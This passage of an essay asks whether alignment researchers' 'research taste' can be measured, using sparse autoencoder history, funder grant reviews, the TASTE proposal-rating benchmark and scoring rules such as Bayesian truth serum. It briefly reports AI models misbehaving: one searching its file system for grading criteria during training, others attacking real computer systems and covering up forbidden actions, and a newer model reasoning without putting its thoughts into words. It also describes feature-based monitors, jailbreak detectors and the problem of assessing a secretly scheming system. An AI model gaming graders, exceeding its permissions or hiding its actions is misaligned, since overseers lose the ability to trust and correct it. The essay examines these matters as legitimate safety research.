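| Negative results that save effort | When other people change their plans | Those who would have done the work | Predict them from known criticisms; persuade people to stop |
| Lower risk from AI | Possibly never | Nobody yet | Repeat the field's current expectations |

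Citations measure attention. A reader who sees that a topic is growing can predict that later papers will cite today's work on it, even with no view on whether that work is right. Tests of how well language models forecast citations therefore use a proxy for whether research pays off.

Follow-up work takes researchers time, so it is a somewhat better sign, although some of them join a busy area because it is busy. In its 2025 "shallow review" of AI safety agendas, Arb Research describes emergent misalignment as a new agenda that quickly led to "a stream of exciting work". Nobody had foreseen the finding behind that work, so a fluent person could not have predicted the stream in January 2025, but almost anyone in the field could have predicted it a week after the first paper came out. Only an early forecast of follow-up work is therefore evidence of taste. Sparse autoencoders also drew a lot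 of follow-up work. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of them in language processing alone.

A developer's use of a method is better evidence than praise that the research paid off, because the developer's engineers have to deal with the method's faults. But companies tend to adopt what their own researchers built, and they rarely publish what a cheaper method would have found if used instead.

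When an agenda fails, the payoff people most often claim is a negative result. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for jobs such as spotting low-quality data, but that simple methods did about as well. In an accompanying post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and were repeatedly fooled by early gains that vanished once they found a strong baseline. They came to see a rigorous negative result as an important contribution, which it is if it changes what other people do. Credit is harder to assign, because the person who shows that an agenda fails has shown different judgment from the person who started it. Anyone whose agenda fails can say that the failure was informative, so the claim means little unless they said beforehand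 which result would make them stop.

Most alignment researchers say they want to lower risk, but it is hard to tell whether an agenda has done so. If no disaster happens, the agenda may have prevented it, another safeguard may have, or there may never have been a danger. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic obstacle, which is that researchers cannot put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or models deliberately trained to misbehave. The same fluent insiders whose taste is in question then judge how well the results apply to the advanced system.

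### Missing outcomes, endorsement and linked fates

Suppose a funder receives ten proposals, accepts one, and sees it succeed. The funder's record of one success out of one would be the same if the other nine would also have succeeded, in which case choosing at random would have worked as well. An agenda has an outcome only if somebody pursues it, so nobody can judge a decision to reject one by its outcome unless another group takes it up. This is a serious gap because much of what people admire as taste consists of rejecting agendas.

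We also have no comparison for the agendas that people do pursue. Gavin, a co-author of the 2023 shallow review, guessed that about 80 people were working full-time on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. To know whether this was a good use of their time, we would need to know what they would have done instead.

Endorsing an agenda can also help it succeed, a problem that Kahneman and Klein's typhoid doctor illustrates. Suppose that a typical agenda has a 10% chance of success with three people on it and a 40% chance with fifty. An unknown researcher who picks agendas at random will be right 10% of the time. A famous one who also picks at random, but whose picks attract fifty people each, will be right 40% of the time, even though neither has any taste. Comparing only agendas of similar size would remove much of this effect but leave fewer agendas to compare.

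Cammarata's interpretability research may become an example. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, he argues for the working hypothesis that researchers can understand most of a network's own neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks about acquiring or working with his employer, the startup Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If a deal brings him more staff and computing power, his approach will produce more results than it otherwise would have. People who backed it early will then seem to have had foresight, which some of them may have had.

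There are also few agendas, and they tend to succeed or fail together. If n outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they tell us about as much about a forecaster's success rate as this number of independent outcomes:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between agendas is 0.5, someone who backed ten interpretability agendas in 2023 effectively made about 1.8 independent bets (10 ÷ 5.5). Correlations like this are plausible because agendas share assumptions and tools. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team lost confidence in sparse autoencoders, it also lost confidence in the techniques derived from them.

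### Sparse autoencoders from 2023 to 2026

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because a single neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate those concepts.

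In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reported splitting a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, which separately represented things like DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Anthropic said the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models looked like engineering rather than science, a bold forecast that came without a date or a probability. A couple of months later, Gavin wrote with "low confidence" that mechanistic interpretability probably had enough people. He was doubting how the field allocated its researchers, not whether the method would work. In his May 2024 forecasts, Casper was sceptical about Anthropic's next paper but more hopeful about the technique.

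Google DeepMind's team had also invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, and had released a large set of them for other researchers to use. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should make something new possible now. The team therefore tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that were absent from the detector's training data. They expected a detector built from a few interpretable features not to rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on new jailbreaks.

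The team compared detectors built on autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a property from a model's internal activity. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about twenty features could fit them, but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The features did help the team notice accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples, though the team thought it could have found these another way.

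On March 26, 2025, the team announced that it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result would not have been enough to justify this, but that other groups had also had disappointing results on other tasks. This evidence was not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. The team predicted that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to be a game-changer any time soon, and plausibly never would be, but would remain useful in some situations, especially for investigating mysterious failures in models. It also speculated that the field had put too much effort into them.

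Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the test was a poor one because even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce detectors that generalize better than a linear probe. If so, the result was evidence against one use of interpretability, but weak evidence about whether the features were real. A DeepMind author replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that performing so much worse suggests the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. He would have been content with a slightly worse result.

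The two sides agreed on more than this exchange suggests. Marks also thought that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already, which is close to the premise of DeepMind's test. He had been treating sparse autoencoders as a fancy way of clustering a model's activity, but during the discussion he recognized that many colleagues had hoped the method would give an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes. He agreed that those colleagues had to revise their views a lot.

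About a year later, in April 2026, Anthropic described how it had used sparse autoencoder features to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during training. Its staff picked features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating), and an automated system flagged transcripts in which those features were unusually active. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would be used to grade its work. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the system revealed. Its account gives examples of what the features caught but doesn't compare the features with linear probes on the same transcripts, so DeepMind's objection still stands.

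Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" for studying safety-relevant behaviour but says that reading transcripts with them "continues to be unwieldy", because even a short transcript can produce thousands of active features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Cammarata finds that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in newer versions of the image model that had seemed most tangled. If he is right, the problem that sparse autoencoders were built to solve was largely a misreading. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, extend the case to language models.

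Meanwhile, some of the people involved moved on to another tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained models to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. The team included both Kantamneni, who had helped produce the negative results on sparse autoencoders, and Marks, who had defended the method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes using the new tool to look for thoughts the model had not put into words. On December 3, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the past year from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models towards work likely to help safety within 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change to present needs, such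 as investigating misbehaviour, and does not present it as a defeat for the old agenda.

Sceptics can therefore say they were right, because sparse autoencoders did not deliver the complete account of a model that many people had hoped for, they lost to simple baselines, and the company most committed to that hope has changed its focus. Supporters can say that a leading developer used the method to find and fix real problems in training. The DeepMind team and Marks each predicted some of both. Nobody defined "game-changer" or attached probabilities to these predictions, so they can't be scored.

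Lamsiyah and colleagues show how the dispute can continue even when everyone has the facts right. They distinguish four ways a sparse autoencoder can succeed: it can recover the true features where those are known, produce features that people can describe accurately, reveal computations that the model actually uses, or help with a practical task. Success of one kind does not imply success of the others. The choice of task also matters. In one test of controlling which language a model replies in, a simpler method scored 84.5 and the sparse autoencoder 42.3, but this is little evidence of whether the features would help someone investigate a strange transcript.

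Peng, Movva and colleagues propose a neater reconciliation in *Position*. They suggest that sparse autoencoders are weak for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind but powerful for discovering new ones. This distinction fits the published results well, but they proposed it after most of those results had come in. It fits Anthropic's monitoring in April less well, because the staff started mainly from a list of known concepts and still found the features useful.

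The date of the assessment also matters. The agenda would have looked like a mistake in March 2025, judged by performance against baselines, and like a success in April 2026, judged by use at a developer. DeepMind's announcement may also have led other groups to leave the area, which would have made further breakthroughs less likely and DeepMind's pessimism more likely to look correct.

### Grading grants and agendas afterwards

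Few funders have published reviews of their past grants. In *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?* (2021), Nuño Sempere reviewed two rounds of grants from a fund that supports alignment research among other work. He searched online for what each grantee had produced in the two or more years since the grant.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
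| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 17 grants Sempere could judge, 11 met or beat expectations, but he had to reconstruct those expectations himself because the fund had not written down probabilities of success. The category of grants with very little information also received more money than any other. A quick search finds people who post their work online, and fluent people post a lot. Someone who spent two years discovering privately that an idea was hopeless would look like someone who had done nothing. Sempere kept his verdicts on individuals private, partly to avoid hurting people who had taken reasonable risks, so nobody else can check those verdicts against later events.

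Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, has done something closer to a proper test. Its staff write down probabilities for what will happen after a grant, such as whether the grantee will reach a certain milestone. Javier Prieto's *How accurate are our predictions?* (2022) covers the 743 predictions scored by then. Their overall Brier score was 0.217, which gives a skill score of about 0.13 against the very weak baseline of always predicting 50%. Prieto attributed most of the result to good calibration and saw more room for improvement in discrimination, which is closer to taste.

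These predictions cover all of the funder's causes, not only AI, and about half were about outcomes no more than two years away. They also concern grants the funder made, so they cannot show whether it turned down better ones. Still, they show that a funder can collect hundreds of scored forecasts from people doing their ordinary jobs. Publishing the alignment forecasts separately, next to those of a well-read outsider, would be more informative than any existing retrospective.

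The shallow reviews record whole agendas rather than grants. When Gavin entered the field, people warned him that it had no settled paradigm. Five years later he agreed, because "the live agendas have changed completely", though this was his impression rather than a count. He also complained that the field has almost no common knowledge of which agendas people have abandoned and why, or which have only changed their names. Without that knowledge, high turnover could mean either that researchers learn quickly from failure or that they follow fashion. And if hardly any agenda survives five years under the same name, someone fluent in the literature could predict that each one will disappear and almost always be correct, without having an opinion about any of them.

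Arb Research tries to track ideas that did not work out, but its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and they acknowledge that they mostly capture work that is already easy to write up as a paper. They are most likely to miss early, awkward ideas, which someone with unusual taste might be the first to back.

### Whether anyone can recognize good work in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first alignment research groups, doubts that the field can tell good work from bad. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argued that a funder could not get great alignment research by paying brilliant people from other fields, because those people would not know where the real difficulties lie, and neither they nor the funder could judge the results. He also proposed what amounts to a test for taste. He wrote that a core alignment researcher must be able to write his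 list from scratch, without prompting, and that reading it and agreeing with it is not enough.

At least the first person to take that test could not pass it on fluency alone. But someone who independently produced a different list of dangers would fail, even if that list were better. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, made a similar complaint in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought the selection of points reflected Yudkowsky's particular interests, and that other people were making more careful arguments elsewhere. As an example, he cited a report from his own organization that described at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity, about half of them also on Yudkowsky's list.

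Their deeper disagreement is about feedback. Yudkowsky holds that people have to align a dangerously capable AI system correctly on the first critical try, since a failure could kill everyone. He expects most experiments on current models to teach little that matters, because he thinks nothing resembling the full problem appears until it is nearly too late. Christiano agreed about the first critical try but argued that researchers can learn beforehand by building small models of alignment failures, seeing which methods work on them, and improving those methods by trial and error. If he is right, a person can earn a record of good choices before the stakes become extreme. On Yudkowsky's view, that record will mostly concern the wrong problem, and the people with the best records may be no better than anyone else once the stakes are extreme.

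Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, grant that science usually recovers from bad judgment through trial and error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a supposed medium for light, and gave it up after experiments and a better theory showed they were wrong. Alignment researchers cannot safely rely on this process when someone eventually has to make an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system is secretly pursuing aims of its own. If the estimate is too optimistic, the developer may release the system before anyone discovers the mistake. People can practise on weaker systems, but they cannot rehearse this particular judgment and learn from a bad result.

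They add that the assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound within its stated limits. Suppose ten papers each provide reassuring evidence about a new system, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Now suppose the papers share an assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that all ten are misleading if it is. The chance that all ten are misleading is then at least 10%, although each paper on its own looks as reliable as before. Fluency offers little protection against this, because someone who has absorbed the field's assumptions is badly placed to notice that ten papers depend on one of them.

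Bowkis and colleagues write mainly about AI agents that do alignment research, whose shared training makes their errors more alike, but they say that human researchers face the same problems to a lesser degree. They say people are bad at supervising some tasks, including deciding which research directions deserve resources. They suggest that agents practice on problems that researchers have already solved but whose answers the agents have not seen. Such problems could be used to test whether an agent or a person judges research well in general, but not whether that judgment carries over to a system more capable than any that people have studied.

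Real but non-catastrophic failures in 2026 give Christiano's side some support. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers now spend much of their effort finding out why. A method that explains such an incident has passed a test that nobody designed to make it look good. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because the models write out their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, so researchers may get less of this feedback from future models.

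## Whether alignment researchers agree on which proposals are good

When nobody can check how a research choice turned out, people usually ask other researchers what they think of it. Grant committees and conferences work this way, and a work test for taste, such as the one MATS tried on its applicants, needs some similar standard for grading. Approval is only a proxy for how the choice turned out, but a team can collect it in an afternoon.

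Disagreement among researchers is evidence that many of them lack taste, though agreement wouldn't prove that they have it. If one of two proposals is better and two researchers prefer different ones, one of them is wrong. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often researchers disagree. They wanted to know whether AI models can judge safety proposals but had no results to check the models against, so they used human judgment as the standard and looked for cases where humans agree.

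### How the researchers rated the proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 projects that full-time researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from each project to questions that might have prompted it. One was how to anticipate attacks that a monitoring system's designers had never tested for. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45. Claude then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a series of mostly automated filters cut these to three per question, leaving 135 short proposals. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones. The team thought this raised quality but somewhat reduced novelty, so the set leans towards ideas that established researchers already liked.

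Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals. Four of them scored each question's three proposals from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (the idea of an experienced full-time researcher), and said whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, and the partners in each pair discussed their disagreements and revised their own scores. The two pairs did not talk to each other, so each could serve as a check on the other.

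The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the opposing pair. Guessing would give 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Judges who agree only 53% of the time can have little skill at picking the better proposal. If two judges each pick the better proposal with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Judges who are right 62% of the time would therefore agree 53% of the time. If they share some of their mistakes, they must be right less than 62% of the time, because shared mistakes increase agreement.

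The researchers' headline rise in agreement, from 53% to 68%, compares everyone's preferences before discussion with only the most confident preferences afterwards. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. Perhaps partners moved towards each other and away from the opposing pair, or the fall may be due to chance.

The conversations do seem to have helped the confident participants. Averaging their solo scores with their partners' gave 57% agreement, no better than their solo scores alone, so the conversations apparently did more than cancel out random error. But the 68% figure is based on 58 preferences, so its margin of error is about 12 points either way, and larger if we account for the same proposals appearing in several preferences.

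### What the 77% describes

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counted as the right answer. The two proposals could come from different questions, which made many more pairs available. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

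Baig and colleagues then estimated how often other researchers would get these pairs right. Often nobody else had rated both proposals, so they drew one score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the answer. For example, if that person gave 4 to a proposal on monitoring and 2 to one on training, the scores would agree with the right answer if one of these researchers gave the monitoring proposal 3 and another gave the training proposal 2. Excluding ties, the scores agreed with the right answer 77% of the time, over 85 pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

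These figures describe cases where someone was very sure and saw a big difference. A funder choosing between two respectable proposals faces the kind of case that the filter mostly removed. The filter did not depend on whether the held-out researchers agreed, so the 77% is not circular. However, the team supported its choice of filters by showing that they raised agreement on the same ratings, so agreement on new proposals might be lower.

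The right answers also come from few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, a second supplied 27, and four of the ten researchers supplied none. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without those pairs, 52 remain and agreement falls to about 70%.

Baig and colleagues call the 77% the researchers' "accuracy", but it measures agreement among raters. Nobody has carried out the projects, so we don't know how often the researchers picked the one in each pair that would turn out better.

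### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and used Claude Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work or how future AI will behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know relevant prior work | 9% |
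| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Gaps in literature fluency account for only 9% of the disagreements. If taste were mostly fluency, we might expect researchers to disagree mainly when one had read something the other had not, and to settle the matter by mentioning it. But all ten already knew the field fairly well, so such gaps were less likely. The 9% also leaves out cases in which neither partner knew the relevant paper, because both would then overrate a stale idea, which would count as agreement.

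Disagreements about what would work are the most promising place to look for taste, because experiments can settle some of them. If one researcher expects a detector to work on new kinds of attack and a colleague doesn't, they can each write down a probability and then test the detector. If someone kept winning such disputes against equally well-read colleagues, that would be good evidence of tactical taste.

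Two researchers could make the same predictions about every experiment and still choose different projects if they value novelty differently. No experiment can settle how much novelty is worth. In one recorded discussion, a researcher preferred a plan to check whether jailbreaks leave traces in a model because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it was unoriginal and preferred another plan. Each understood the other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking.

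### How AI models did

The models scored between 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 60% (Fable 5), each with a margin of error of about ten points. They have read far more of the literature than any researcher, so their scores could serve as a baseline for fluency. If so, the held-out researchers' 17-point lead over Fable 5 measures something the researchers share beyond published knowledge.

On the 52 pairs without the four most common proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a gap that could easily be chance. Some of the models' errors also came from applying the wrong criterion. Both the human raters and the models were told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still favoured proposals that answered it well. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs from different questions and 31% on the 18 pairs from the same question, a score that rose to 47% when the team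 hid the question.

One reader of the team's announcement objected that the researchers could discuss their judgments, and agreed better than chance only after doing so, while the models had no such opportunity. One author accepted both points and said a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. But he defended testing the models alone, arguing that a capable reasoning model should make better use of extra thinking time than of a script that imitates a conversation. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as the team let it reason for longer, though most models showed no such gain. The reader still wondered whether debate between several models would close the gap.

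The solo ratings support this objection. When the team applied the same confidence and score-gap filters to ratings made before discussion, agreement was 59% on pairs from different questions and 46% on pairs from the same question. These are not the same sets of pairs as the benchmark's 92, so the comparison with Fable 5 is rough, but the results give no sign that a researcher working alone would beat Fable 5.

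Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that the models had used little reasoning and could not search the web. He doubted that either group had given a considered opinion. Misreading caused 17% of the disagreements, which suggests he was right about the researchers. Real selection can be hurried too. In December 2025, the team entered two model-written proposals in the first round of selection for the fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

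The researchers' agreement may partly reflect fluency in the literature. Baig and colleagues asked five leading models which proposal in each pair was newer relative to existing work. These judgments correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, whereas the models' judgments of importance correlated at only 0.07 to 0.23. The models largely ignored novelty in their own choices. Two evenly split yes-or-no judgments with a correlation of 0.4 match 70% of the time. The models' novelty scores were graded, so this is only a rough guide, but a well-read judge who always picked the newer proposal might have agreed with the researchers more often than Fable 5 did.

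A model can also score well by learning about the judges. In the main test, each model was instructed to predict a particular researcher's taste and set aside its own. In a further test, the models saw examples of each researcher's past ratings, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 66%. But the models' explanations often relied on the researchers' simple habits, such as one's tendency to mark down projects that used synthetic data. A new employee who learned that habit would agree with this researcher more often without getting better at choosing research.

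### Rating arguments instead of projects

Alignment researchers also have to judge arguments that no experiment can settle. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) suggest that people can often assess an argument even when they cannot establish its conclusion. The team collected 951 critiques of 442 positions in AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects. They rated each critique from 0 to 1 for overall quality and on narrower criteria, such as whether its claims were correct and whether it attacked a central point.

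One of their examples shows how fluency can mislead. The position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

The first critique makes a familiar philosophical objection, that premise 1 already contains an "ought". The objection fails because premise 1 only reports what somebody believes, which is an ordinary fact. Three human raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and described the supposed error as a well-known fallacy. A better critique locates the problem in premise 2, which endorses Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs along with all her others. The raters gave that one 0.95, 1 and 1. Anyone can check the reasoning, so the raters' agreement is better evidence here than it would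 be about whether a proposal is promising.

To measure agreement more generally, four of the raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two more scored some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their ratings. They were told to change a score only for reasons about the argument itself, not merely because others disagreed. The average gap between a rater's scores and the group's final average was 0.08 to 0.13 before the meetings and 0.06 to 0.07 after them, with only three large disagreements remaining. For GPT-5, the best model in the team's 2025 tests, the gap was 0.17.

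The raters sometimes agreed closely on how strong a critique was while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. Shared conclusions can't explain this agreement, so the raters were probably responding to the quality of the reasoning. But they were a small group of collaborators and could share standards of good reasoning. Cooper and colleagues also warn that long critiques by team members almost always got high ratings and have a distinct style. A judge could match many of the ratings by recognising that style.

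Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the team ranked models mainly by their agreement with her. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) later used the dataset to score models by how close they came to one reference rater on 747 critiques. A model can score higher on such a measure by reasoning better or by becoming more like that rater.

### Bayesian truth serum

Some methods try to learn more from opinions by asking a second question: what will everyone else say? Drazen Prelec introduced the best known, Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. It rewards people for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Each respondent's main score is:

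Information score = ln(share who gave that answer ÷ average predicted share)

Respondents also earn a prediction score, which is higher the closer their predictions come to the actual shares.

Suppose ten researchers say whether a proposal is promising. Four say yes and six say no, but all ten had predicted that only two would say yes. Those who said yes each score ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2), or 0.69, while those who said no each score ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8), or −0.29. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than predicted.

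Under certain assumptions, people can maximise their expected score by answering honestly. A researcher who likes the proposal can take her own reaction as evidence that others like it too, so she should expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. Someone who dislikes it should expect the same of "no". The original proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and that the group is very large. In a group of ten, each person's answer changes the share of "yes" answers by ten percentage points.

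*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method on a problem close to judging fluency. Participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to know the invented ones, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. The method could catch an applicant who pretends to have read the literature, but it could not separate taste from real fluency, because a person with either can answer honestly.

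The method also doesn't reward being right. If ten researchers all favour an agenda because they have read the same posts, and all predict that everyone will favour it, each gets an information score of ln(1 ÷ 1), or zero, whether the agenda is good or bad. The method would be more useful if many researchers privately doubted a popular agenda and each thought they were nearly alone. Doubt would then be more common than they had predicted, and the scoring would reward them for admitting it.

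Predictions about other people's answers can still help identify who is knowledgeable. In *bayesian truth serum*, Prelec's research group at MIT uses "meta-knowledge" to mean knowledge of what other people know. Someone who knows something unusual can often predict that most people will get the answer wrong, while those people expect to be in the majority. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) used this idea in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* to combine forecasts on 500 yes-or-no problems with known answers. Their method outperformed the existing methods they compared it with.

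A researcher with taste should show this pattern of answers when they back an undervalued direction and know that colleagues will reject it. A crank who knows that everyone disagrees with him shows the same pattern. The 500 problems had known answers, which made it possible to show that the method favoured knowledgeable people, but there is usually no such check for research agendas.

A simpler version picks whichever answer is more popular than people predicted, and its record is mixed. In one study in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, it did worse than other ways of combining answers among the 32 people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. It did best among people with top scores on a knowledge test, so the method may depend on asking fluent people. Lehmann (2024), who reviewed such methods, suggests that simple and intuitive ones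 may be easier to test and apply.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a more direct method, which divides skilled forecasters into two groups and scores each person by how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. This works even for questions nobody will ever be able to answer, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented.

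Forecasters could match one another without effort by all writing down zero. Karger and colleagues argue that this won't happen if everyone knows that at least one participant will do the work properly, and if everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same answer. Each forecaster then has to do the work too in order to match that participant.

They tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten things that would soon be known, including temperatures, oil prices and Covid-19 cases. One group competed for prizes under Brier scoring. A second group, under reciprocal scoring, competed to match a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control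 group. Brier scoring had a small advantage on a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecasts.

So people who try to match good forecasters can make good forecasts themselves. But these participants were trying to match a panel that had already proved its skill on questions with checkable answers, and much of the information they needed was public. Neither condition holds for choosing alignment agendas, where we are still trying to find the people with proven skill.

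A result from 2025 shows what happens when the panel is wrong. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the outcome that actually occurred when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts gave it 8.6%. Suppose one forecaster had said 60% and another 2%:

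| Forecast | Squared gap from the superforecasters | Squared gap from what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.333 | 0.160 |
| 2% | 0.000 | 0.960 |

Reciprocal scoring ranks the second forecaster far ahead of the first, and the Brier score does the reverse. Anyone who foresaw the result and knew the superforecasters' opinions would have had to hide what they foresaw to win under reciprocal scoring.

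Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters have a reason to ignore private information, and they propose using large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence as a forecaster, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. With five alignment researchers on the other team, it is 0.9^5, or 59%. Taste is also harder to share than a newspaper article, because a researcher may be unable to explain why an idea seems promising.

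Their mathematical model also assumes that each forecaster receives the truth plus an independent random error, so the errors tend to cancel out in the average. If everyone has read the same misleading papers, their errors go in the same direction and remain in the average. A forecaster who corrects for the mistake then moves away from the group and loses points.

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions settled by 2025 had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Their records on short-term questions were therefore little help in choosing a panel whose long-term views we could trust.

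Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose extending this kind of scoring to judgments such as how much we could learn from a question or how insightful an explanation is. But a person would earn points for knowing which questions other forecasters value, even if nobody would learn much from those questions.

### Shared taste and shared reading

A given rate of agreement can come from skill or from reading the same things. If two researchers each pick the better proposal 80% of the time and make independent errors, they will agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), the same rate as the confident raters in TASTE after discussion.

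Now suppose two researchers cannot tell good proposals from bad. On 36% of pairs, they have both read a popular post that favours one of the proposals, and they follow it. On the other 64%, they guess, and agree half the time. They therefore also agree on 68% of pairs (36% + 32%).

Discussion could raise agreement by helping people notice a real flaw or by reminding them of the field's accepted opinion. Using held-out raters doesn't rule out the second explanation, because people who have never discussed a proposal may still have had the same mentors and read the same forum. All ten TASTE raters came through two organisations, and Baig and colleagues caution that the raters' views may not represent those of other safety researchers.

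Someone could tell the two explanations apart by carrying out both projects in each pair and judging the results by a standard set beforehand. Skilled researchers would have picked the better project 80% of the time, while those who followed an uninformative post would have picked it half the time, however confidently they had agreed.

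## A research-taste test for applicants

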